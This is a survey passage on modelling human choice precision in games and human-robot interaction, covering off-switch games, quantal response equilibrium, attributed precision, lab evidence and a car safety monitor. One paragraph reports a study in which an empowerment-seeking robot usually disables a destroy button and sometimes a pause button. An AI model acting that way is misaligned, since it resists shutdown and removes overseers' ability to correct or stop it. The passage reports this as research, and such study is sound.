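In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), the robot is unsure whether the person will choose rationally. Its decision depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the action's average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each case. With the paper's values, if the person is equally reliable in both cases, the robot should defer when the person is right at least 89 per cent of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly replaces the Boltzmann curve with a yes-or-no variable for whether the person acts rationally.

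This approach doesn't need a β, but it ignores how much is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational person is more likely to stop an action worth −10 than one worth −1. Assigning both actions the same probability of error makes deferring look less valuable than it is.

Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot learn the person's values from noisy comparisons before it decides whether to defer. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of those values never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it only roughly. However, the simulations give the robot the person's true noise level, so they do not test a misspecified coefficient. An earlier paper on the same game, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), acknowledges that the person and robot are unlikely to share a prior in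 practice.

They also show that a person can look noisy because their values conflict. Someone choosing between a better-paid job and a more interesting one may choose differently on different days. A robot that interprets this as a low β would be more likely to take the decision away from them. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they cannot compare the options.

Zhu and colleagues' assistant treats the rationality coefficient as unknown, but its user can always reject a proposal, so the assistant never has to decide whether to override the user.

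Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid inferring goals altogether. Their robot tries to keep people able to achieve a wide range of possible goals, and it uses a model of human error to judge what they can achieve. If a Boltzmann person chooses from a menu in which one option meets their goal and is worth one unit more than the rest, the best number of options is about

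(exp(β) − 1) / (ζ − 1),

where ζ sets how much the robot favours reliable success over variety. With ζ = 2, which they suggest, this gives about 2 options at β = 1 and 19 at β = 3. Underestimating β therefore restricts people's choices even when the robot never overrules them.

Heitzig and Potham's robot also asks people to confirm commands. If a person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent, the robot should ask for one confirmation. By their formula, it should ask for two if the mistake rate is 30 per cent. It should ask for none if the rate is 49 per cent, because the person would get about half of the confirmations wrong too.

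The same objective can make the robot resist control. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot usually disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to press the button too often or people depend on the robot too heavily. A robot that overestimated how often people would press pause could therefore disable that button too.

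## Models of players who misjudge each other's precision

The robots discussed so far model a person's choice as depending only on the options and on how precisely the person chooses. Often the outcome also depends on what someone else does. A cyclist who waits for a slowing car may be choosing badly, or may be choosing well but doubt that the driver will stop. A model that leaves out this doubt treats the wait as an error.

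Game theorists have models that separate these explanations. They call a player's rationality coefficient the player's precision, λ. Attributed precision, μ, is the precision that one player believes another has, and it may be wrong.

### Quantal response equilibrium

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended the Boltzmann model to games. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with expected payoffs as the values, and correctly predicts how often the others choose each option.

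Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each can give way or hold out. If exactly one gives way, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 6. If both give way or both hold out, nobody crosses and both get 0. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) analyses a game with these payoffs and a precision of 0.4 for both players.

If each driver expects the other to give way half the time, giving way is worth 1 on average and holding out is worth 3, so both give way only 31 per cent of the time, less often than expected. If each expects the other to give way a quarter of the time, both options are worth 1.5, so both give way half the time, more often than expected. Expectations match behaviour only at 39 per cent, which is the QRE.

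At λ = 0, the drivers would give way half the time. As λ grows, the rate in the QRE where both drivers behave alike approaches 25 per cent. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Goeree and colleagues point out that this rate must lie between 25 and 50 per cent if random errors affect both options in the same way. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that QRE can fit any behaviour in any game without that condition, so the condition makes the model testable.

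QRE assumes that the drivers know exactly how often each option is chosen, even in versions that give them different precisions. In the standard version, they also share one λ and know it. Goeree and Louis (2018) object in *M Equilibrium* that the equations behind a QRE can only be solved numerically. It seems inconsistent to assume that people who make mistakes with simple choices have found the solution. Drivers could learn the 39 per cent from experience if they used the same bridge every day, but not if they were meeting there for the first time.

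Players who know each other's precision may still be unable to deduce the QRE. In *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, Liu and Maccheroni (2023) work out what players can conclude when they all know how errors are distributed and know that the others reason from this too. At the bridge with λ = 0.4, a driver gives way between 8 and 69 per cent of the time, whatever they expect the other to do. A driver who knows that the other will stay within this range gives way between 20 and 63 per cent of the time, and further steps of this reasoning narrow the range to a single value, the QRE of 39 per cent. With λ = 4, the first step rules out almost nothing and later steps rule out nothing more, so the drivers would need some other reason to expect the QRE.

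### Wrong beliefs about who is precise

A simpler game shows the effect of wrong beliefs more clearly, because only one player has to think about the other. Row can take a sure 5 or gamble. The gamble gives Row 8 if Column plays L and 0 if Column plays R. Column gets 2 more from L than from R, whatever Row does.

Column plays L 60 per cent of the time at precision 0.2, 88 per cent at precision 1 and 98 per cent at precision 2. The gamble is worth more than 5 on average if Column plays L more than 62.5 per cent of the time, so Row's best choice depends on Column's precision.

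Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, let players differ both in precision and in what they believe about the precision of others. They call the general model subjective quantal response equilibrium (SQRE). For a player i with one opponent k, it has three equations. The first is the Boltzmann formula, here for a player with precision λᵢ choosing option a:

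Pᵢ(a | λᵢ) = exp(λᵢ · Uᵢ(a)) / Σ exp(λᵢ · Uᵢ(a′)).

The second gives the probability that player i expects the opponent to choose option b:

Bᵢ(b) = ∫ Pₖ(b | λ) · fᵢ(λ) dλ.

Here fᵢ is player i's belief about the opponent's precision, as a probability density. The integral averages the behaviour of every possible opponent, weighted by how likely player i thinks each one is. The third equation turns this expectation into an expected payoff for each option:

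Uᵢ(a) = Σ Bᵢ(b) · uᵢ(a, b),

where uᵢ(a, b) is what player i gets if the two choose a and b, and the sum runs over the opponent's options. In an SQRE, all three equations hold at once for every player at every precision. The belief fᵢ can differ between players and can depend on a player's own precision. Nothing requires it to be correct.

The model allows only this kind of mistake. Players still have common knowledge of Pₖ, the way an opponent of any given precision plays, which means that they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Row and Column can therefore disagree about how likely Column is to have a precision of 0.2, but they agree that a Column with that precision would play L 60 per cent of the time.

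This shared knowledge is easy to get in the gambling game, since Column's choice doesn't depend on Row. It is much harder to get at the bridge, where to know how a driver with precision 2 behaves, the other driver must also know what such a driver expects. Because of this requirement, Rogers and colleagues still call the model an equilibrium, even though players' expectations about actual behaviour may be wrong.

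With a free choice of λ and beliefs, SQRE can produce any frequency of gambling between 0 and 100 per cent. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that it makes precise predictions only with further restrictions on beliefs.

### Correct beliefs, truncated beliefs and the cognitive hierarchy

One restriction, which Rogers and colleagues call heterogeneous QRE, is that everybody has the correct belief about the mix of precisions. If half of all Columns have precision 0.2 and half have precision 2, Columns play L 79 per cent of the time, and a Row with λ = 1 also gambles 79 per cent of the time. Row has to average the Columns' behaviour rather than their precision, because a Column with the average precision of 1.1 would play L 90 per cent of the time.

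If all players have the same precision, this model becomes ordinary QRE. Fitting ordinary QRE to a mixed group underestimates the group's average precision. The single λ that matches these Columns is 0.66, well below their average. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that this always happens in symmetric games with two options of unequal expected payoff when players' precisions differ. As with the careful and careless raters, no single value fits at every level of stakes.

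In another restriction, truncated QRE, players have correct beliefs about the proportions of less precise opponents but ignore opponents whose precision is above some limit, which rises with the player's own precision. Rogers and colleagues offer three reasons why players might ignore these opponents. First, someone who could work out what a more precise player would do would usually want to do the same. Second, people are often overconfident about their relative skill. Third, thinking about more kinds of opponent takes effort, and the benefit may not justify it.

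Suppose a third of all players have precision 0, a third 1 and a third 2, and each player recognises only those less precise than themselves. The last column of the table shows what happens when we multiply all three precisions by the same number and let that number grow without limit.

| Row's precision | Columns that Row recognises | How often Row expects L | Row gambles | Row gambles with correct beliefs | Row gambles in the limit |
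|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No expectation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | Precision 0 | 50% | 27% | 79% | 0% |
| 2 | Precision 0 and 1 | 69% | 74% | 93% | 100% |

A Row player with precision 1 gambles less often than one who chooses at random, because the player with precision 1 thinks every Column player chooses L only half the time. Greater precision therefore doesn't always make a player with wrong beliefs behave more like a perfect one.

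In the limit of truncated QRE, everyone except the random players makes the best choice given their beliefs, and players differ only in how many kinds of opponent they recognise. This is the cognitive hierarchy model that Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, which describes players by how many steps ahead they think and usually assumes that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution. Rogers and colleagues prove that, for almost all games, the overall choice frequencies of truncated QRE approach those of the cognitive hierarchy model.

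Truncation can only lower a player's estimate of the others' precision, so it can't describe a Row who overestimates Column's precision, as Row might well do after watching Column play L ten times in a row.

### Two numbers for each player

A whole distribution of beliefs is hard to estimate from a few choices. Weizsäcker's model, from *Ignoring the rationality of others* (2003), replaces it with a single number, so each player has their own precision, λ, and an attributed precision, μ. In the gambling game, Row's expectation depends on μ:

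expected frequency of L = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μ)).

Row's choice then depends on λ as well:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (8 × expected frequency of L − 5))).

If μ equals Column's true precision, Row's beliefs are correct and the model reduces to QRE. If μ always equals Row's own λ, Row believes Column is exactly as precise as Row. Rogers and colleagues mention an earlier model by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber that makes this assumption for every player.

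At the bridge, the model also has to specify what each driver thinks the other expects. In a simple version, each driver calculates a QRE in which their own precision is λ and the other's is μ, then plays their own part in it. If the two drivers use different numbers, each can be surprised by what the other does.

A 1994 model by Stahl and Wilson already allowed some players to misjudge the precision of others. As Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) describe it in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, the model has three levels of player. Level 0 chooses at random, level 1 responds noisily to level 0, and level 2 responds noisily to what it expects of level 1. Level-2 players have their own precision and a separate estimate of level-1 players' precision, which may be wrong.

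Stahl and Wilson interpret a low estimate of μ partly as a belief that some opponents choose at random, so μ is not always a belief about one typical opponent. Row expects L about 60 per cent of the time if μ is 0.2, but also if Row thinks that a quarter of Columns have precision 1 and the rest choose at random. These beliefs lead to different predictions when the stakes change. If L were worth 10 more to Column than the other action, Row would expect L 88 per cent of the time under the first belief and about 62 per cent under the second.

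### Noisy introspection

The equilibrium models so far require players to know how the others' choices depend on precision. *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (Goeree and Holt, 2004) drops this requirement. Its model is designed for games that people play only once, and each further layer of "what I think you think" is noisier than the last.

Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, compare this to looking ahead in chess, where it gets harder to picture the board with every move. They define the model in terms of noise, the inverse of precision. In terms of precision, it is

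choice frequencies = R(λ₀, R(λ₁, R(λ₂, …))), with λ₀ ≥ λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … falling towards 0.

R(λ, belief) is the Boltzmann response to a belief at precision λ. The innermost layers are nearly random, and each other layer responds to the one inside it. In Goeree and Holt's version, noise grows by the same factor with each layer inward. If the factor is 2 and the drivers at the bridge have a precision of 0.4, the layers are as follows.

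| Layer | Precision | Frequency of giving way |
|---|---|---|
| What I do | 0.4 | 37% |
| What I think you will do | 0.2 | 42% |
| What I think you think I will do | 0.1 | 45% |
| The next layer | 0.05 | 48% |
| Very deep layers | Almost 0 | 50% |

Each driver expects the other to give way 42 per cent of the time, but each does so only 37 per cent of the time. QRE rules out such a gap between expected and actual behavior. The model still makes a single prediction, because the deep layers of reasoning are so noisy that the starting belief doesn't matter. Even if we stopped after four layers, starting from the belief that the other driver always gives way, or never does, would change the answer by less than half a percentage point.

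Other models are special cases of this one. It gives a QRE if precision is the same at every layer and the calculation converges. If precision is infinite for the first k layers and zero after that, it becomes the level-k model, in which each player best responds to someone exactly one level below. In the gambling game only two layers matter, because Column doesn't need to think about Row. If noise grows by a factor of 5 from the first layer to the second, a Row with λ = 1 behaves exactly as in Weizsäcker's model with μ = 0.2.

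Expecting other people to be noisy has a different effect from being noisy oneself. In one version of the game that Goeree and colleagues study, ten boxes in a line contain 19, 18 and so on down to 11, followed by 20 in the last box. Each player picks a box and gets the number in it, plus another 20 if it is immediately to the left of the other player's box. A player who is sure the other will take the 20 should pick the 11 next to it, for a total of 31. A player who expects the other to pick at random has a one in ten chance of the bonus with any box but the last, so the best choice is the 19, which yields 21 on average. A player who is sure the other will take the 20 but is error-prone would still pick the 11 most often.

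Liu and Maccheroni point out that noisy introspection makes sense only if noise represents mistakes. If it represents hidden tastes instead, as in McFadden's model, and everyone knows how those tastes are distributed, there is no reason for the tastes to look more random at deeper layers of thought.

Noisy introspection assumes that noise grows with each layer of reasoning, while other models leave this open. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, estimate a separate error rate for each layer, and in their experiment the errors increased with depth.

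### A distrustful player who looks random

An analyst who fits a shared λ to Row's choices assumes that Row and Column are equally precise and that Row knows it. The table shows the results when Row's true precision is 1 and Row's belief about Column's precision varies.

| Row's attributed precision, μ | How often Row expects L | Value of the gamble to Row | Row gambles | Shared λ that fits Row best |
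|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 4.79 | 45% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 88% | 7.05 | 89% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 98% | 7.86 | 95% | 1.2 |

The estimate is right only in the table's middle row. In the top row, the distrustful Row gambles 45 per cent of the time, but the model can't match this because its lowest prediction for any shared λ is 48 per cent, at λ = 0.13. Lowering the shared λ makes Row expect less of Column, which favours the sure 5. But it also makes Row less sensitive to the difference in expected payoff, which pushes the prediction back towards 50 per cent.

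A λ of 0.13 describes someone who chooses almost at random. Offered a sure 8 or a sure 5, this person would take the 8 only 60 per cent of the time, whereas the real Row would take it 95 per cent of the time. The analyst has mistaken a fairly precise but distrustful player for a nearly random one.

Including Column's choices in the fit doesn't solve the problem. If Column also has a precision of 1 and the analyst has the same number of choices from each player, the best shared λ is about 0.47. It predicts that Row gambles 59 per cent of the time and Column plays L 72 per cent of the time, when the true figures are 45 and 88. Giving each player a separate λ, while still assuming that both have correct beliefs about each other, makes the estimate for Row even worse. Anyone who knew that Column plays L 88 per cent of the time would prefer the gamble, so every positive λ predicts that Row gambles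 more than half the time. The best fit for Row is therefore λ = 0, which means choosing completely at random.

M equilibrium, Goeree and Louis's alternative to QRE, doesn't cover this Row either. It allows a player's beliefs about the opponent to be wrong only if the player still ranks their own options as they would with correct beliefs. Row could therefore attribute any precision above 0.26 to Column, but at μ = 0.2, Row wrongly ranks the sure 5 above the gamble.

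Row's distrust might disappear with experience. In Gressani's (2015) *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games*, each player chooses their own precision by weighing its benefits against its costs, and their estimate of the other's precision approaches the truth as data accumulate. But if Row sees Column's move only after gambling, and nearly always takes the sure 5, Row will learn very slowly.

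Adding μ to the model allows the correct explanation, but one gambling frequency isn't enough to identify it. The 45 per cent fits λ = 1 with μ = 0.2, but also λ = 0.3 with μ = 0.075 or λ = 5 with μ = 0.24. It is compatible with any λ from 0.21 upwards, though μ must be below 0.26. The analyst can measure λ separately by offering Row choices between two sure amounts, where Column plays no part, and then calculate μ from the gambling frequency.

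That value still depends on what Row thinks Column wants. Row would gamble equally often if Row thought Column had a precision of 1 but gained only 0.4 from playing L, because only the product of precision and payoff matters, as with β and reward. Row may also dislike risk. The analyst can check this by replacing Column with a machine that pays out 88 per cent of the time and telling Row the odds. If Row still prefers the sure 5, distrust of Column was not the main reason.

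## What experiments with human players show about attributed precision

In laboratory games, people often play as if their opponents were less precise than they really are. Weizsäcker's *Ignoring the rationality of others* re-analyses choices from three sets of experimental data, letting players' own precision, λ, and the precision they attribute to their opponent, μ, vary from person to person. On average, players significantly underestimated their opponents' precision.

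A single choice frequency can't separate λ from μ, but choices from many games can. When one option beats another by the same amount whatever the opponent does, as L did for Column in the gambling game, the choice depends only on λ, so researchers can use it to estimate λ. They can then estimate μ from choices like Row's, provided the rest of the model is right.

### A very low estimate and a likely explanation

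Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior*, show how much the estimate of μ depends on the rest of the model. They combined nine data sets covering 128 games, drew 400 choices from each data set, and fitted Stahl and Wilson's model with three levels of player. In the fitted model, with payoffs in cents, level-1 players had a precision of about 3.1, but level-2 players attributed to them a precision of about 0.03. A player with a precision of 3.1 practically always takes an option worth ten cents more than the alternative, while a player with a precision of 0.03 takes it 57 per cent of the time.

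People are unlikely to misjudge each other's precision by a factor of a hundred. Level-2 players in this model think everyone else is at level 1, so the model can represent a belief that some opponents choose at random only through a very low μ. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore tried versions in which players respond to a mixture of all lower levels.

In versions with levels 0 to 2 and one shared precision, where players considered only the level directly below, a free μ made a held-out tenth of the data nearly 300 times as probable as a correct μ did. Where players considered all lower levels, a free μ made the same data only about three times as probable. The models that predicted best for their number of parameters all assumed that players had correct beliefs about precision, and in one of them the shared precision was about 0.20.

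Players in these better models still underestimate others, because they ignore anyone at their own level or above and so overestimate the share of random players. People underestimate their opponents under both explanations, but in different ways, so a designer who needs predictions at new stakes has to choose between them.

### Seventeen matrix games

Rogers and colleagues compared models with correct and truncated beliefs, using the choices of 74 students at Caltech and UCLA. Each student played up to 17 matrix games once, with a new anonymous partner each time. Together, the students made 1,210 choices. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the students' choices.

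| Model | One setting for all 17 games | A separate setting for each game |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1,239 | 1,103 |
| QRE | 1,192 | 1,134 |
| Varied precision, correct beliefs | 1,183 | 1,132 |
| Varied precision, truncated beliefs | 1,164 | 1,093 |

Random choice scores 1,329, and a model that predicted the actual choice frequencies in every game would score 1,055. With one setting for all games, QRE achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice, and truncated beliefs achieve 60 per cent.

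Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of wrong beliefs, because both models let precision vary and have two parameters. The model with truncated beliefs fits better by about 18 points in the first column. Some of this difference may come from how the models distribute precision, since the one with correct beliefs spreads it evenly over an interval and the truncated one uses a Poisson distribution. The likelihoods also treat the 1,210 choices as independent, although each student made as many as 17 of them.

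No single λ suited every game. Fitting QRE to all the games together gave a λ of 0.10, but fitting each game separately gave values from 0.03 to 0.98 in 15 games and infinity in the other two. Rogers and colleagues warn that these differences are hard to interpret, because the same change in λ affects behaviour more in games with larger payoff gaps. The cognitive hierarchy model was even less stable across games, fitting better than QRE when each game had its own setting but worse when all the games shared one.

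QRE and the cognitive hierarchy fit most of the games about equally well, differing by five points or more in only five of the 17. Over 74 choices, a five-point difference means one model gives a typical choice a probability about 7 per cent higher than the other does.

Duplicate options produced one of the larger gaps between QRE's predictions and players' choices. In a matching game that listed the row player's "down" option twice, QRE predicted that players would choose one of the two copies about half the time, but they did so only 22 per cent of the time. An analyst who did not notice the duplicates might have attributed the gap to the players' beliefs.

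### A bet that nobody should accept

The same students played 25 rounds of a betting game, which gives clearer evidence of low attributed precision. The computer draws one of four equally likely states. Player 1 learns only whether the state is one of A and B or one of C and D. Player 2 learns whether it is A, D, or one of B and C. If both bet, they receive these points, worth a cent each:

| State | Points for player 1 | Points for player 2 |
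|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

If either player declines the bet, each gets 36 on average. A precise player 2 declines in state A. Player 1 should therefore decline after hearing "A or B", because the bet could go ahead only in B, where player 1 loses. Player 2 should then decline after hearing "B or C", and player 1 after hearing "C or D". Each step relies on the other player having taken the previous step.

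If player 1 hears "A or B" and thinks player 2 bets at random, betting seems to gain half a point on average. The real opponents bet 5.5 per cent of the time in A and about 45 per cent of the time after hearing "B or C", and betting against them lost between five and six points.

QRE can explain this betting only with a low λ, which makes players imprecise in every decision. It predicts that player 2 will bet 13 per cent of the time in A, where betting always loses, and decline 21 per cent of the time in D, where betting always wins. Players actually made these mistakes 5.5 and 3.3 per cent of the time. The model with truncated beliefs predicts about 5 per cent for each, because it lets players be precise themselves while underestimating the precision of others. It also fit the data better, with a negative log-likelihood of 1,024, compared with 1,052 for QRE and 1,074 for the cognitive hierarchy.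 A model with varied precision and correct beliefs scored 1,052, no better than QRE.

Betting declined only slowly over the 25 rounds, so people don't necessarily correct such expectations quickly.

### Precision that changes with the game

Low attributed precision could explain why people play well in state A and badly after hearing "A or B", but the second decision is also harder, so their own precision may be lower. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, using 93,460 choices made online by 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two options per player.

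They scored each model on a scale from 0 (random choice) to 100 (a neural network that predicted choices directly from the payoffs). Nash equilibrium scored 24. A model with one step of reasoning, risk aversion and the same precision in every game scored 82. They then assumed two steps of reasoning and let neural networks set λ and μ for each game, which raised the score to 96. Varying players' own precision contributed more to this gain than varying the precision they attributed to others.

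Precision was lower in games that required more steps of reasoning or harder trade-offs between options. The researchers combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new participants. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure that they had chosen well (0.24). These correlations are modest, but the researchers did not use either measurement to fit the model.

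The difficulty of a game may therefore explain part of the shift in λ that Rogers and colleagues found. But Zhu, Peterson and colleagues did not ask people what they expected their opponents to do, so the division between λ and μ in their study still depends on the form of the model.

### Asking people what they expect

*A Model of Noisy Introspection* compares how well its model, in which noise grows with each layer of reasoning, Nash equilibrium, and QRE fit choices from 37 one-shot matrix games. Goeree and colleagues later tested a version of the model on beliefs as well as choices. They had 144 students in Zurich play variations of the game with ten numbered boxes, then guess how many of the other 23 people in the room would choose each box.

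The researchers fitted each model to choices in one version of the game, then used it to predict choices in the other five versions and beliefs in all six. A score of 0 means the predictions were as accurate as random guessing, and 100 means they matched the observed frequencies. In every model in this table, players make an error less often when it would reduce their payoff more.

| Model | Do players expect others to make errors? | Score for choices | Score for beliefs |
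|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k (two versions) | No | 49 and 60 | −1 and −5 |
| Nash equilibrium with errors | No | 63 | 44 at most |
| QRE | Yes | 79 | 66 |
| Noisy introspection | Yes | 81 | 64 |

People seem to expect noise in others. Only 14 of the 432 guesses put everyone in the same box, and most spread people over three to seven boxes. A spread-out guess is weak evidence by itself, because the guesser may instead expect the others to be precise but to reason differently from one another.

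QRE, which assumes that players' beliefs are correct, predicted both choices and beliefs about as well as noisy introspection, which allows beliefs to be wrong. The results do not show that people expect too much noise from their opponents, so underestimating opponents may matter more in some games than in others.

The estimate of people's own precision also depends on what the model assumes about beliefs. From the same choices, QRE gives a λ of 0.32 per point and noisy introspection gives 0.54. QRE also treats lasting differences between people as noise. In the experiment, 27 per cent of players picked the same box all three times they played a game, whereas QRE predicted 6 per cent and noisy introspection predicted 17 per cent.

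### Beliefs that vary from one moment to the next

In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2020) asked people for their beliefs about the same game five times, without telling them any results in between. A person's highest and lowest answers differed by 23 percentage points on average. People's choices changed with their stated beliefs, so the variation wasn't just careless reporting.

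Such variation can look like imprecise choice. Suppose Row in the gambling game always picks the better option given their current belief about how likely Column is to play L, but that belief varies uniformly between 55 and 78 per cent. The gamble is better whenever the belief is above 62.5 per cent, so Row gambles 67 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumed a constant belief at the average of 66.5 per cent would estimate a λ of about 2.3, even though Row never picks the worse option given their belief.

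To compare noise in beliefs with noise in choices, Friedman and Ward first predicted each person's choices as if that person acted on their stated beliefs without error. They then allowed for errors in choices but replaced each person's varying beliefs with their typical one. The two predictions were about equally accurate, so the two kinds of noise seem to matter about equally.

Their results also include a clear exception to the rule that people underestimate each other's precision. In their games, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. The experimenters varied the prize for matching on one of the two options. The matchers chose each option roughly half the time, whatever the prize, but their opponents expected them to go for the larger prize almost every time. The matchers made the more familiar mistake, expecting their opponents to choose slightly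 more randomly than they actually did.

They also found that, in every game, the matchers picked the worse option more than half the time over some range of stated beliefs. No value of μ could explain this, because a Boltzmann model with positive λ predicts that a person will pick the better option more than half the time, whatever they believe.

### How much the fit depends on the form of the noise

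Most of these estimates combine choices from many people, and a group of Boltzmann choosers need not behave like any single one. Suppose a group chooses among three options worth 2, 1 and 0, and half its members choose at random while the other half always pick the best. The group picks the best option 67 per cent of the time and each of the others 17 per cent. A single chooser with λ = 1 would also pick the best option 67 per cent of the time, but would pick the middle one 24 per cent and the worst 9 per cent.

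Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, proves that a single hypothetical chooser can represent almost any group of differing people, but that the noise in this chooser's values usually cannot be independent and identically distributed across options. An analyst who insists on the Boltzmann form may therefore attribute behavior to a mistaken belief when it results from differences between people.

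Relaxing the Boltzmann form can make the model too flexible. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that QRE can fit any behaviour in a single game unless the noise must be both independent across options and identically distributed. Without both requirements, a good fit in one game is no evidence for the model. The Boltzmann form rules out some behaviour, especially in games with many options, but it may rule out very little in a symmetric game with two options.

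Haile and colleagues recommend comparing related games and assuming that the noise stays the same between them. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum turned this idea into a statistical test in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2018). When players have two options, the test checks whether they choose an option more often as its expected advantage grows. In a series of matching games, the test rejected QRE when all the players' choices were pooled, but for more than half of the players individually it could not reject QRE. Differences between people could explain this, but so could having much less data for each person, which makes the test less likely to detect a failure.

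The test calculates expected payoffs from the opponents' actual choices, so a player who responds sensibly to a wrong belief about those choices can fail it. The test also assumes that the noise stays the same, which can be false if precision falls in more complex games, as Zhu, Peterson and colleagues found.

### What a robot designer can use

The fitted values do not transfer to a robot. Rogers and colleagues' λ of 0.10 means that a gap of ten cents gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favor of the better option, but a designer can't use it to work out how a cyclist weighs three seconds of waiting against a small risk of being hit. The stakes in the experiments were also very low. The online players could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents, from one randomly selected game out of 20.

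The players also could not see their opponents, signal to them or learn their habits, which is how people mostly judge each other in traffic or at work. A pedestrian who has crossed the same road for years may have a much better idea of how drivers behave. The laboratory results on attributed precision are therefore likely to be most relevant to first encounters, such as meeting a delivery robot on the pavement. Even then, the students were judging other people, and they might expect a robot to be more or less precise than a person.

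Some of the patterns are still useful as starting assumptions. A designer should allow λ to fall when a decision requires more reasoning about the other side, and should not assume that people know how precise others are. Most of the evidence favours a prior that places μ below the other side's true precision, but the prior should leave room for overestimates like those in the matching games. When testing the robot, the designer can also repeatedly ask people what they expect it to do, because their choices alone may not show whether they are imprecise or their expectations are changing.

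## Adding attributed precision to a robot's model of a person

A car joining a roundabout has to predict how the other drivers will react to it, because it can get in only if one of them makes room. Fisac and colleagues' drone does not model such reactions. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) also uses β as model confidence, but its model lets the other driver react to the robot.

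In this model, the driver either follows or leads. A follower knows the robot's plan and chooses her own path in response. A leader chooses first and expects the robot to fit in with her. The probabilities of her possible paths are

follower: P(path) ∝ exp(β × her reward if the robot carries out its plan)

leader: P(path) ∝ exp(β × her reward if the robot makes its best response to that path).

Her reward covers speed, comfort, keeping to her lane, progress and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving. The robot infers her role and β together:

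1. It assigns a probability to each of six combinations, made up of two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), and updates these with Bayes' rule from how both cars have just moved.
2. It predicts her next two seconds under each combination, averages the predictions, and discards any path with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It finds the strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the remaining paths.
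4. It looks up the unsafe set for these limits, which contains every situation in which a driver acting within them could force a collision whatever the robot did. When the robot reaches the edge of this set, a safety controller takes over from its planner.

If neither role fits, the probability shifts to β = 0.1 for both. Almost every path then stays in the prediction, and the unsafe set grows towards its full size, which covers everything the driver could physically do.

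Tian and colleagues compared this adaptive set with the full set in 20 simulated interactions for each row of the table. The override rate is how often the safety controller took over.

| Scene and simulated driver | Override rate, full set | Override rate, adaptive set | Gain in the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, driver fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Roundabout, noisy driver | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
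| Roundabout, distracted driver | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Motorway, driver fits the model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Motorway, noisy driver | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| Motorway, distracted driver | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

No run ended in a collision. The distracted driver ignored the robot and held the same controls throughout, so the adaptive set had almost no advantage.

Both the game and β contributed to these results. When the researchers removed β and trusted the game completely, the robot hit the distracted driver in a quarter of the roundabout runs. When they kept β but assumed that people ignore the robot, a driver who made room looked irrational, and the safety controller took over about as often as with the full set.

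The researchers also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The adaptive set was smaller than the full set, and the monitor flagged fewer interactions as unsafe when using it, though it still flagged some. Even with the smallest set the method could have produced, calculated afterwards from the manoeuvres people actually made, the monitor was more cautious than the drivers. Replays can't show how people would respond to a car that used the monitor.

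### A pedestrian who doubts the robot

β describes only the driver's own choice in this model. A leading driver expects the robot's best response, which fixes her attributed precision at infinity. A follower needs no attributed precision because the model assumes that she already knows the robot's plan. Someone who would like to go first but doubts that the robot will give way fits neither role. Her β falls and the unsafe set grows, so the robot may end up waiting for someone who is waiting for it.

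The gambling game shows what a second coefficient would change. Suppose the distrustful Row is a pedestrian, Column is a robot, and L means that the robot yields. Waiting is the sure 5, and crossing is the gamble, worth 8 if the robot yields and 0 if it does not. Both have a precision, λ, of 1, but the pedestrian attributes a precision, μ, of 0.2 to the robot. She therefore expects it to yield 60 per cent of the time instead of 88, and crosses 45 per cent of the time.

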